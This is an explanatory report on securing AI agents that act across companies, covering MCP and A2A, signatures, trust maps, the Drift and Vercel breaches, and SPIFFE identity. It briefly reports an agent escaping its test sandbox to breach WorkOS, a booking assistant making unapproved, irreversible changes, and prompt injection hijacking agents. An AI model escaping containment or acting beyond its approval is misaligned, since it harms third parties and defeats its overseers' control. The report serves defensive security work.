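# Trust between organisations whose AI agents work together: zero-trust checks, federated identity, mutual attestation and tamper-evident records

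## What changes when agents of different organisations work together

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose its own steps and acts through tools, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. Companies first ran agents on their own systems and for their own staff. Increasingly, one company's agent sends requests to another company's agents and systems, for example to buy parts or book a lorry. Neither company can log in to the other's machines or read the instructions given to the other's agent, yet each acts on what the other sends.

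In security engineering, a trust domain is the set of systems and identities that one organisation administers and vouches for. Inside its own trust domain, a company can inspect a misbehaving program, correct it or switch it off. When a request crosses into another domain, the receiving organisation, whose data or systems the request would touch, has to allow or refuse it based on what it can check from outside the sender's domain.

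### How an agent differs from an ordinary service

Companies' computers exchanged orders and invoices long before agents existed. A conventional ordering service takes a message in a fixed format and follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so a partner can test it once and expect the same behaviour later. *A2A and MCP*, a guide from the A2A Project, which develops a protocol for agents, explains that such tools usually answer in a single exchange, while agents hold longer conversations, keep track of a task as it changes and behave less predictably.

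The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe an agentic system in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as a large language model combined with tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning process. People give the system a goal, and it works out the steps itself. These steps may satisfy the wording of the goal but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they force restarts.

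In one such case in August 2026, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and it removed another customer from a waiting list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026, citing ABC News). The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The assistant belonged to a consumer, so the case is little evidence of how often corporate agents do such things. It does show that an agent's actions can affect others who had no say in how it worked, here the gym and the displaced customer.

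An agent's behaviour also depends on its model and its instructions, and its owner can change either without telling anyone. Even if both stay the same, the model can give different outputs for the same input. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) therefore argue in *AI Identity* that a credential, which an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do, can establish what the agent is without guaranteeing what it will do next. They add that an attacker can subvert an agent without changing its model, either by stealing the agent's credentials or by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

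Finally, some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job, and many rely on the output of other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts, and that other agents come to rely on. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. This scenario involves only one organisation, but when the chain runs through several, no single company sees all of it.

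### What the two main protocols do

Two open protocols give agents from different makers a common way to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an AI application to tools and data through a standard interface, which its team compares to a USB-C port. For example, a company can let its agent read a stock database by putting an MCP server in front of it. The server lists the available operations and the inputs each one needs, and the agent calls the operations it needs. The AI company Anthropic created MCP and published it in November 2024. By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

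Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers conversations between independent agents. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes how an exchange works. An agent's owner publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of the agent's skills, its address and the security checks it requires. The owner can sign the card so that readers can detect changes. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. A simple request may get an immediate reply. Longer work becomes a task with its own identifier, and the agent working on it can report progress, deliver results or pause until the other side supplies more information or authorisation. That agent decides how to complete the task and doesn't need to reveal its inner workings to the agent that assigned it.

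Keeping each agent's internal workings hidden makes A2A practical between companies, since no supplier wants customers looking into its pricing system. It also creates a difficulty, because a customer who cannot see how the work is done must rely on the supplier for everything between the request and the result.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. MCP was among its first projects in December 2025, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had more than 250 members and that its main backers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A2A already carries traffic between companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives the example of Tencent's messaging app WeChat, which is connecting to the assistants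 of Huawei and other phone makers so that users can start a message or a call through the assistant.

Neither MCP nor A2A settles whom to trust. Otsuka and colleagues found that MCP excludes identity from its scope by design and that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other standards. The newest MCP version, from July 2026, requires each request to name the program that sent it, but the sender fills in that name as plain text.

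### A purchase that passes through three companies

Suppose a manufacturer, A, runs a purchasing agent that is allowed to order parts worth up to €20,000. The agent orders from the sales agent of a supplier, B. B's agent then books delivery with the agent of a freight company, C. The agents exchange messages through A2A, and each uses MCP to reach its own company's systems: A's stock records, B's price list and C's lorry schedule. Without further checks, the companies assume the following.

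| Step | Who relies on whom | What the company takes on faith |
|---|---|---|
| A gives its agent the task and the €20,000 limit | A on its own agent | The agent will read the instruction as A meant it and stay within the limit |
| A's agent asks B's agent for a quote | A on B | The agent that answers belongs to B, and B will honour its price |
| | B on A | A real customer is asking, and A will keep B's prices confidential |
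| A's agent places the order | B on A | The order comes from A's agent, A allowed that agent to spend this much, and nobody has tampered with the agent |
| B's agent books transport | C on B | The booking comes from B, B will pay, and B may pass on A's delivery address |
| | B on C | C will send the lorry and use the address for nothing else |
| | A on B and C | B chose a carrier that A would accept, and C will look after A's goods |
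| The parts arrive late, or never | Each on the others | The other companies' records show what the agents really sent |

Businesses also take much of this on trust when people handle their trade. But a sales clerk who receives an odd order can phone the customer, and a phone fraudster can make only so many calls in a day. Agents can place orders faster than any clerk could query them, so checks that once relied on a person sensing something was wrong have to become explicit.

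The €20,000 limit shows where such checks can fail. A set the limit and stores it in its own systems. If A's agent orders parts for €26,000, B has no reason to refuse unless the order includes information about the limit that B can verify. C is even further removed, because it has no dealings with A and learns what A wants only through B.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Evidence can replace part of this faith, and most of the evidence uses a handful of cryptographic tools.

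A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a one-line order or a whole film into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit of a price in the order gives a completely different one. No one has published a practical way to find two different documents with the same SHA-256 hash. If A and B each hash their copy of a contract and the results match, they hold the same text.

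A hash doesn't show who wrote the text. To prove that it did, A needs a key pair, which is two linked numbers that a program generates together. A keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing.

With the private key, A can produce a digital signature. A's software computes the hash of the order, H(order), and combines it with the private key:

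signature = Sign(private key, H(order))

A's agent sends the order and the signature to B. B's software computes the hash of the order that arrived and runs a second calculation:

Verify(public key, H(order), signature) = valid or invalid

The result is "valid" only if the order has not changed since A's software signed it and the signer held the matching private key. A thief who copies the key can also produce signatures that pass. A signature can also be valid when the order is foolish or an attacker persuaded the agent to place it.

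B also has to know that the public key belongs to A. It can check this with a certificate, a short document that contains a name, a public key and a period of validity, signed by an issuer who vouches that the name and the key belong together. To check the signature, B needs the issuer's public key, which may come with its own certificate. The chain of certificates ends at a trust anchor, a public key that B has already decided to accept as a starting point. With certificates, B doesn't have to collect every customer's key in person, but it has to rely on the issuer to have checked the names properly.

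An access token gives one program limited permission to use another, and OAuth is a widely used standard built on such tokens. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a user who wants a service to print photos stored on another website. Instead of giving the service a password, the user logs in to an authorisation server that the photo website trusts, and that server issues the service a token that limits what it can access and for how long. With the password, the service could do anything the user can, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which would also lock out every other service that uses it. In the parts example, B's authorisation server could issue A's agent a token that allows it to place orders for the next hour and do nothing else.

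The simplest tokens, called bearer tokens, work for anyone who holds them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that bearer tokens and API keys (fixed passwords for programs) do not prove identity, and that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. When an agent carries them between tools and networks, they can be stolen from more places.

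### Who is asking, and what it may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that requester is allowed to do what it asks. Signatures and certificates are mainly used for authentication, and access tokens are mainly used for authorisation.

B must check separately who sent a request and whether it was authorised. B may be certain that A's agent sent the €26,000 order but should still refuse it, because A never authorised that sum. A stolen bearer token may carry all the right permissions, yet B cannot tell who is presenting it. Many companies cannot yet tell even which of their own agents sent a request. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If five agents share one key, B can tell that the order came with A's key but not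 which agent sent it, and A may be unable to find out afterwards.

Zero trust is a design rule under which an organisation checks every request on arrival, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), compares the older way of protecting a network to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. An attacker who gets past the network's checkpoint can move around inside it. Zero trust keeps the trusted area as small as possible by placing a component close in front of each database or service to allow or refuse each request. B therefore checks an order from A even if A has been a customer for ten years and the order arrives over a private line. Having let A's agent see a price list also gives B no reason to let it see the customer list. The guide describes zero trust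 as a way to reduce uncertainty that cannot be eliminated.

For B to check a credential that A issued, the two companies need some form of federation, which here means that separate organisations accept one another's credentials. This kind of federation is unrelated to federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays in separate places.

### The order of the work

Anyone setting up or assessing a connection between A, B and C can start by mapping which agents reach which systems, and through whom, because they can't protect a route they don't know about. Each agent then needs an identity that the other companies can check, and only the authority its task requires. Where sensitive data is at stake, a company may also ask for evidence of what software the other side's agent is running. B and C use all of this to decide whether to allow each request. They also need records that reveal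 any later alteration, and a way to withdraw trust from a single agent or a whole partner. The written agreement between the companies settles who is responsible for harm, and staged attacks test whether the arrangement works as intended. A, B and C can then judge how much they still have to trust without being able to check.

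## Mapping who can reach what through whom

A trust map is a diagram of who can act on what across several organisations. Its nodes are organisations, agents and data stores. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can read, change or instruct the second. Someone who steals the first node's credentials can usually do the same. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything a thief could reach with one stolen credential. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes a common way of finding it by starting from one holder of permissions and listing every resource that holder can reach.

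It makes sense to draw the map before adding a connection, because a new arrow to a partner joins all the arrows the partner already has. Breaches involving a third party rose by 60% and now make up 48% of the total, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a summary of the company's yearly data breach study.

### The map for A, B and C

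Suppose A's security team draws the map before its purchasing agent places its first order with B, and finds two things nobody had mentioned. Last year A gave B's sales agent a token for reading A's stock records, so that B could plan its production. Also, a software company, D, hosts B's sales agent and stores its tokens, and does the same for C's booking agent.

| From | To | What the arrow allows | Basis |
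|---|---|---|---|
| A's purchasing agent | A's stock records | Read stock levels | Credential |
| A's purchasing agent | B's sales agent | Ask for quotes, place orders | Request |
| B's sales agent | B's price list and customer records | Read prices, read and change orders | Credential |
| B's sales agent | A's stock records | Read stock levels | Credential (last year's token) |
| B's sales agent | C's booking agent | Book lorries in B's name | Request |
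| C's booking agent | C's lorry schedule and delivery addresses | Read and change bookings | Credential |
| D | B's sales agent and C's booking agent | Run both agents and use their tokens | Credential |

The last column matters because a thief with a credential gets in directly, while one who can only send requests is limited to what the receiving agent will do. A request can still do damage, for instance by carrying a prompt injection. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) likewise draws two graphs. The first shows which services call which, and the second shows how a stolen credential leads to others.

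An analyst can find what a stolen credential reaches by starting at the node it belongs to, marking every node its arrows lead to, and repeating this from each newly marked node until no new ones turn up. If a thief takes over A's purchasing agent, the first step leads to A's stock records and B's sales agent. The thief can read the stock levels and place orders in A's name. B's sales agent may then book lorries with C to deliver the goods, but it should not hand over B's customer records just because a customer asks.

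A theft at D exposes much more. The thief gets the tokens of both hosted agents, which give access to B's prices and customer records, C's schedule and delivery addresses, and A's stock records. A has no contract with D and may never have heard of it.

A's team should also check what access lies behind the last node. The MCP server in front of the stock records may log in to A's database with an account that can also read supplier contracts. If a caller can trick the server into using that wider access (the "confused deputy" problem), the thief at D could read what A pays B's competitors.

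### Trust that passes through a partner

A's position towards D is an example of what *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) calls transitive trust. A customer trusts a visible company, and that trust extends to suppliers that the company chose and the customer never saw. The company can only partly observe how careful those suppliers are, because questionnaires rely on the suppliers' own answers and a certificate describes a supplier's controls on one date.

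In November 2025, an attacker breached Mixpanel, an analytics company that worked for OpenAI, and exported OpenAI users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and similar account data. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems, and the export contained no chats, passwords or API keys, but OpenAI still had to notify its users, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Chen and Anwar conclude from this breach that a company should draw its security boundary along the paths of trust and data, because legal ownership doesn't show who is exposed. One case can't show how often companies are exposed this way. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) offers some statistical support, finding that the number of breaches among suppliers' suppliers helped to predict a company's own risk. This correlation doesn't show that the breaches spread along the chain.

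### Drift, August 2025

The theft at D closely resembles a real case involving Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Many had also connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Clari/Salesloft's security notices page, *Trust Center*, reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and downloaded material from several repositories. The intruder then entered Drift's systems at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked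 the tokens on 20 August.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told the site that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. On a trust map, Drift would be one node with credential arrows leading to hundreds of organisations.

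The intruder was mainly after more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Sales and support records can contain these because customers sometimes paste a key or a log file into a message when they ask for help.

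Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, described its own case in detail. The intruder logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days learning how the support system worked, and on 17 August copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later searched the same text and found 104 API tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. If the intruder had managed to use one, the route would have run from Drift through Cloudflare's Salesforce account to a Cloudflare customer that might never have used Drift.

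Data stores therefore need outgoing arrows too. For example, if someone at A emailed B a login for A's supplier portal to sort out an invoice, and B filed the email with its customer records, the map needs an arrow from those records to A's portal.

Affected companies learned about the theft slowly. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reports that Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no hint that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare heard that it was affected on 23 August and told its own customers on 2 September. In its first notice, Salesloft also said that customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. When a partner reports a break-in, it's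 safer to assume that the intruder can use every connection the map shows leading out of that partner, even those the first notice doesn't mention.

Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce. It said this significantly reduced the risk to its customer data. Its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all of Drift's connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Sophos also asked suppliers that were connected to Drift whether the intruder had reached them. When it published its notice, two had said no and one had not yet answered.

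The Drift breach may have led to another. Gainsight, which makes customer management software, confirmed that it was among the companies hit through Drift. In November 2025 attackers used Gainsight's own connections to Salesforce, and Google counted more than 200 potentially affected accounts, as CyberScoop reported. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) quotes the security executive Denis Calderone, who described the Salesloft breach as exposing Gainsight, and Gainsight as exposing its customers. CyberScoop linked both campaigns to the same criminal group or its associates, which fits Calderone's account but doesn't prove that the first theft made the second possible. Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026) reports that a breach at the business intelligence platform Klue reached at least five security companies through their Salesforce connections.

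### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Drift's customers had chosen to use Drift, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a customer of Context.ai.

In June 2025 Context.ai released a consumer office product whose AI agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a Vercel work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let that one employee give the product broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and documents.

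In March 2026 Context.ai found and stopped an intrusion into its AWS systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike and told one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, after it heard from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it starts and often include database passwords and API keys. The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, and Vercel found that a limited number of customers were affected. Vercel published its first notice on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October.

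Written as arrows, the route was:

Context.ai → employee's Google account → employee's Vercel account → Vercel's internal systems → customers' settings → whatever the keys in those settings open

The last step can expose hundreds of environment variables. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that a single project on Vercel commonly has 10 to 30, so a company with 50 projects could keep 500 to 1,500 there. The report is less reliable on dates. Its first version said that the attacker had been inside for 22 months, which Trend Micro corrected to about two months after Context.ai had published its statement. The companies' own notices are a better source for the order of events, although both companies have an interest in how readers divide the blame.

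Vercel could not have found this connection in its supplier list, because Context.ai was not a supplier. The connection existed only as a permission in Google Workspace. A trust map therefore has to start from the permissions in force, such as OAuth grants, API keys and service accounts, and use contracts to fill in the rest. For A, this means looking for tools that its buyers have connected to their work accounts, and asking B and C to do the same.

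### Where the agents came in

Both incidents were credential thefts. Neither Drift's chat agent nor Context.ai's office agents misbehaved, and the attackers did not need to trick a model, so better-behaved models would not have prevented either theft. The agents mattered because they had to act in other companies' systems, which led their makers to store many tokens in one place.

A model's behaviour can also start an incident, as happened at the login provider WorkOS in October 2026. An AI agent that a security researcher was testing on hacking tasks escaped from its isolated test environment. It found an internal WorkOS tool that was open to the internet and got in with a predictable credential meant only for software development. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first gained access on 25 October and copied records in bulk on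 30 October. The tool combined data from the company's sales, support and messaging systems, so one weak credential gave access to data from all of them. Because WorkOS had no connection with the researcher that anyone could have mapped, a complete map also needs a node for "anyone on the internet", with an arrow to every system that answers requests from outside.

### How likely it is that some partner falls

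Few companies have only one partner. Suppose a company has n partners, and each has a probability p of suffering a serious compromise in a given year. A partner gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the partners' risks are independent, all n of them get through safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one compromise) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 40 partners and a yearly probability of 2%, assumed for this example, the result is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Halving either the probability or the number of partners lowers the result to about 33%.

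The probability that a partner is compromised has to include the risk from its suppliers. A thief gains control of B's sales agent by compromising either B or its supplier D. If each company has a 2% risk of its own, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, about twice what A would estimate from B alone.

A break-in at a partner doesn't always reach the company. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) therefore uses a separate probability, q, that an attack on a supplier carries over to its customer. If each of the 40 partners has a 2% chance of a break-in and q is 25%, the chance that at least one attack reaches the company is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.25)^40, or about 18%. The trust map helps estimate q, which is high for a partner that holds a broad token to the company's data and low for one that can only send requests.

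The weakest assumption here is that incidents at different partners are independent. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites earlier work in which incidents at different companies were either positively correlated or unrelated. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) explains that insurers' models often include common risk factors, which are causes that many companies are exposed to at once. A shared supplier is one such factor. The next table keeps each partner's total risk at 2% and changes only where that risk comes from.

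| Source of each partner's 2% risk | At least one of 40 compromised | All 40 compromised in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 55% | Practically zero |
| Half from one shared supplier, half separate | 34% | About 1% |
| Entirely from one shared supplier | 2% | 2% |

When partners share a supplier, the chance that at least one of them is compromised in a given year is smaller, because they tend to be compromised in the same years. But losing every partner at once, which would otherwise be almost impossible, could then happen once in a hundred years, or once in fifty. The chance of losing them all matters more to a manufacturer that keeps a second carrier in case C fails. If both carriers run their agents at D, the second offers little protection against a theft there.

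However the risks depend on one another, the chance of at least one compromise can't exceed n × p, here 80%. Taipale and Lainio use a similar sum to compare designs without guessing how incidents are linked. They give each system a weight for the harm its loss would do, multiply it by the sum of the probabilities of the compromises that would expose that system, and total the results. A can do this roughly on paper. If it gave the supplier contracts ten times the weight of the stock levels, the MCP server's over-broad account would be the first thing to fix.

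### What removing standing access does to the map

Standing access is permission that stays valid when no task needs it. B's token for A's stock records, for example, works at any hour and would keep working if B stopped supplying A. Each row in the next table keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more.

| Change | What a thief at D can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | B's prices and customer records, C's schedule and delivery addresses, A's stock records and perhaps A's contracts |
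| A cancels B's token and sends B a weekly stock figure instead | The same at B and C, but none of A's own systems |
| B gives its agent access to one order at a time | At B, only the orders in progress during the theft |
| C moves its booking agent away from D | At C, only what the booking agent will do for a request in B's name |

The first change takes A almost no effort and removes every credential arrow into its systems. It doesn't protect data A has already sent out, such as the delivery address in C's records.

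Short-lived tokens help only if a thief can't renew them. Many OAuth systems issue a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. If D stores the refresh token, the thief has standing access. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds of token. Even without a refresh token, a thief who remains in D's systems can wait for the next order and use the access granted for it. Removing standing access shortens the time a thief can use stolen access and limits each theft to the current task.

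If only 10 of the 40 partners need standing access, limiting it to them reduces the chance of a break-in at a partner with that access from 55% to 18%, assuming break-ins are independent. This doesn't make a break-in at any given partner less likely.

Dividing a company's own systems into separate trust domains can also limit the damage. Taipale and Lainio tested this by replaying recorded traffic between services divided into one to six domains. Expected harm was up to 36% lower than with a single domain, while added delay stayed within a fixed limit. They made up the risk figures, so another company shouldn't expect the same percentage. They also warn that the gain can disappear when services in several domains accept credentials from one issuer, because an attacker who controls the issuer can bypass the boundaries. If B and C both accept tokens from the same login provider, that provider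 belongs on A's map as a separate node.

The map goes out of date quickly. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new suppliers with a role in its services, including Drift. One practical rule is to redraw the affected part whenever a partner adds a supplier or an agent gains a tool.

### Findings that should stop a connection

A should not connect its purchasing agent to B, or should suspend a connection already running, while any of these is true:

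- Nobody can say who owns an agent, a token or a data store on the route.
- A partner's credential opens more than its task requires, as when a token for stock levels also leads to supplier contracts.
- A partner can keep renewing its access without anyone at A approving it again.
- One stolen credential at a supplier would open the accounts of all its customers, as at Drift.
- Records that a partner can read contain working passwords, keys or tokens.
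- B can't name the suppliers that store credentials for the connection, or won't tell A before it adds another.
- Employees can give an outside application full access to their work accounts without approval.
- An internal tool on the route answers requests from the public internet, or accepts a credential meant for testing.
- The backup for a critical partner depends on the same supplier or credential issuer as the partner it would replace.

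## Giving an agent an identity that another organisation can check

A trust map shows which agents should be able to reach a system, but not who sent a particular order to B. The order names A's purchasing agent as the sender, but anyone could have typed that. A therefore has to give its agent an identity that B's software can check by itself for every order.

### What the identity has to name

"A's purchasing agent" can mean several different things. Otsuka and colleagues separate four layers of identity, which look like this for the parts order:

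| Layer | In the example | What usually identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model the agent runs on | A hash of the model's files, or a model card |
| Configured agent | The model plus A's instructions and the tools A has given it | An Agent Card, or a hash of the instructions |
| Running instance | The copy handling this order on one of A's servers | A short-lived certificate |
| Person or company behind it | A, and perhaps the buyer who assigned the task | An access token or another signed grant |

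Thousands of companies may use the same model, so its name doesn't show whose agent is calling. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training and intended uses, doesn't prove that A runs that model. One configured agent can run as thousands of copies at once. If one copy places a bad order, A needs to know which one, so it can stop that copy and find out what it had been reading. Only the last layer has legal standing, so B can't invoice a program.

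Older standards often blur these layers. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion of this problem at IETF 127, a meeting of the internet standards body. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but people using OAuth have not always been clear whether the identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters more once an agent can create sub-agents.

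A shared API key identifies none of the four, because any program or thief with a copy can send it. NIST describes a related habit of people lending agents their own passwords. If a buyer at A did this, B's records would show that the human buyer placed the order, and neither company could prove otherwise.

Issuing separate identities by hand would be impractical in a large company. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which include service accounts and scripts as well as agents. Those businesses had 144 non-human identities for every human one.

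### How B checks a request from A's agent

Engineers call a program running for a particular purpose a workload, and much of the technology for identifying workloads predates AI agents. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying them. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain and a path, for example `a.example/purchasing-agent/4821` for one running copy of A's agent. Another organisation can check the agent's identity in four steps.

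**A and B exchange trust anchors.** A publishes a file, called a bundle, with the public keys that verify its certificates. B's administrator enters the file's address, the method for checking that the address is genuine, and the name of A's trust domain. The companies need a safe way to pass on these three values. Email generally isn't one, according to the standard, because an attacker can forge or alter it. B's software then fetches the file automatically to pick up new keys, every five minutes unless A has suggested another interval. This lets B recognise A's agents, but A has to set up a second link to B's keys before its agent can tell that a quote comes from B. SPIFFE's tutorial *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* shows how to set up this exchange between two servers.

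**A issues a short-lived certificate.** When a copy of the agent starts, its software generates a key pair and requests a certificate from A's identity service. The service checks the requesting process, for instance which machine and account it is using, and then signs a certificate for that copy that is valid for, say, one hour.

The agent's software combines the order with the intended recipient, the time and a number it has never used before. It signs the hash of the whole with the copy's private key and sends the certificate with the order.

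**B checks what arrives.**

| Check | What B's software does | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Looks up the keys stored for the trust domain in the name, and verifies the certificate's signature with them | A certificate in A's name that C signed |
| Name | Compares the full name with the agents B has agreed to deal with | A's recruitment agent ordering parts |
| Expiry | Compares the period of validity with the clock | Yesterday's certificate |
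| Key possession | Verifies the order's signature with the public key in the certificate | A thief who copied only the certificate |
| Recipient and freshness | Confirms that the order names B, is recent and carries a new number | An old order that someone sends again |

Two signatures do most of the work:

Verify(A's issuing key, H(certificate), certificate signature) = valid

Verify(agent's public key, H(request), request signature) = valid

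The first ties the agent's public key to a name that A vouches for, and the second ties the order to that key. The private key never leaves the agent's machine, so a thief who copied the message could not use it to write a new order, as they could if it contained an API key. For access tokens, NIST's August 2026 post recommends a similar protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which makes a token useless without a matching private key.

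A thief who breaks into the agent's machine can still copy the private key. If A renews the certificate every hour, a key stolen at a random moment works for half an hour on average and an hour at most. Like short-lived tokens, short-lived certificates don't stop a thief who stays on the machine. This is a particular worry for B's sales agent, which runs on D's computers.

After a successful check, B knows that the order came from a program that holds the private key for a name A recently certified. B doesn't yet know whether A authorised the order or what the agent is running.

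### Each company vouches only for its own names

The issuer check is easy to get wrong. Suppose B keeps the public keys of A, C and its other partners in one pool, and accepts a certificate if any key in the pool verifies it. An intruder at C could then issue a certificate for `a.example/purchasing-agent/4821`, sign it with C's key and order parts at A's expense. B's software would accept the order because the certificate has a valid signature from a known partner.

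SPIFFE therefore forbids merging the keys of different trust domains. B has to store A's keys under A's name and use them only to check names in A's domain. Web browsers, by contrast, keep one list of trusted certificate authorities and accept a site's certificate from any of them.

The name has to come from B's administrator, because the key file doesn't contain it. Suppose B rents web space from D and publishes its keys at an address that begins with `d.example`. If A's software took the trust domain from that address, it would store B's keys as D's, and B could pose as D. SPIFFE's specification includes a similar warning about a web host and its customer. D could also impersonate B to A without touching B's agent, because whoever controls the server can replace the keys in the file.

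SPIFFE advises a company not to share a root key, the key at the top of its certificate chain, between its trust domains. If A's test and live systems share a root key, and B's software checks the key but ignores the domain, an experimental agent at A could place real orders.

### Ways for companies to recognise each other's agents

The exchange above suits two companies that already know each other. Other methods reduce the work when there are many partners, or let strangers check each other.

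Two companies can check each other's agents without a special standard if their administrators swap public keys, read the hashes to each other over the phone and store the keys. No outsider can interfere with the exchange, and this may be the best choice for three or four partners. But someone has to repeat the process whenever a key changes, which discourages frequent changes. SPIFFE federation automates the updates, and a company that hasn't installed SPIFFE can still fetch a customer's keys and check them.

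The IETF's WIMSE working group is extending this approach to workloads that run on different companies' systems. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes the overall design, and *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines the credentials. According to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, the group is also working on two ways for a program to prove that it holds its key. The program can sign each request, as A's agent does above, or both sides can prove possession of their keys when they open an encrypted connection. The second is simpler, but the proof covers only that connection, so if B's connections end at a gateway, the systems behind it have to rely on the gateway to identify the caller.

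Another draft, the IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), lets B find the keys for a trust domain it has never encountered and confirm that they belong to that name. The draft deliberately leaves open whether B should trust the domain. A fraudster can register a plausible company name and publish valid keys for it.

Otsuka and colleagues assessed a set of standards and guidelines in April 2026 and rated only the combined entry for WIMSE and SPIFFE ready for production, and only for identity. That rating fits SPIFFE better than WIMSE, whose documents are still drafts. They also found the security sections unfinished in AIMS, an individual's draft that combines existing standards into a design for agents.

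#### A common anchor

OpenID Federation replaces separate introductions with a third party that everyone accepts. Suppose a trade association acts as trust anchor for A, B and other manufacturers. A publishes a signed statement about itself, containing its public keys and the name of the association. The association publishes a signed statement about A, which also contains A's keys. B, which already has the association's public key, collects the two statements and checks the association's signature on one and A's on the other. B then knows that A's keys belong to a member.

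The chain can be longer, as in an example from *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where a wiki used by the physics project LIGO has to recognise a login service at Umeå University. The login service's chain runs through the university and the Swedish federation SWAMID to eduGAIN, which links academic federations internationally. An anchor can also authorise trust marks, which are signed statements that a member meets a stated requirement. These could cover a security audit, but Hedberg and colleagues say the standard largely does not provide confidence in a member's reliability or conduct.

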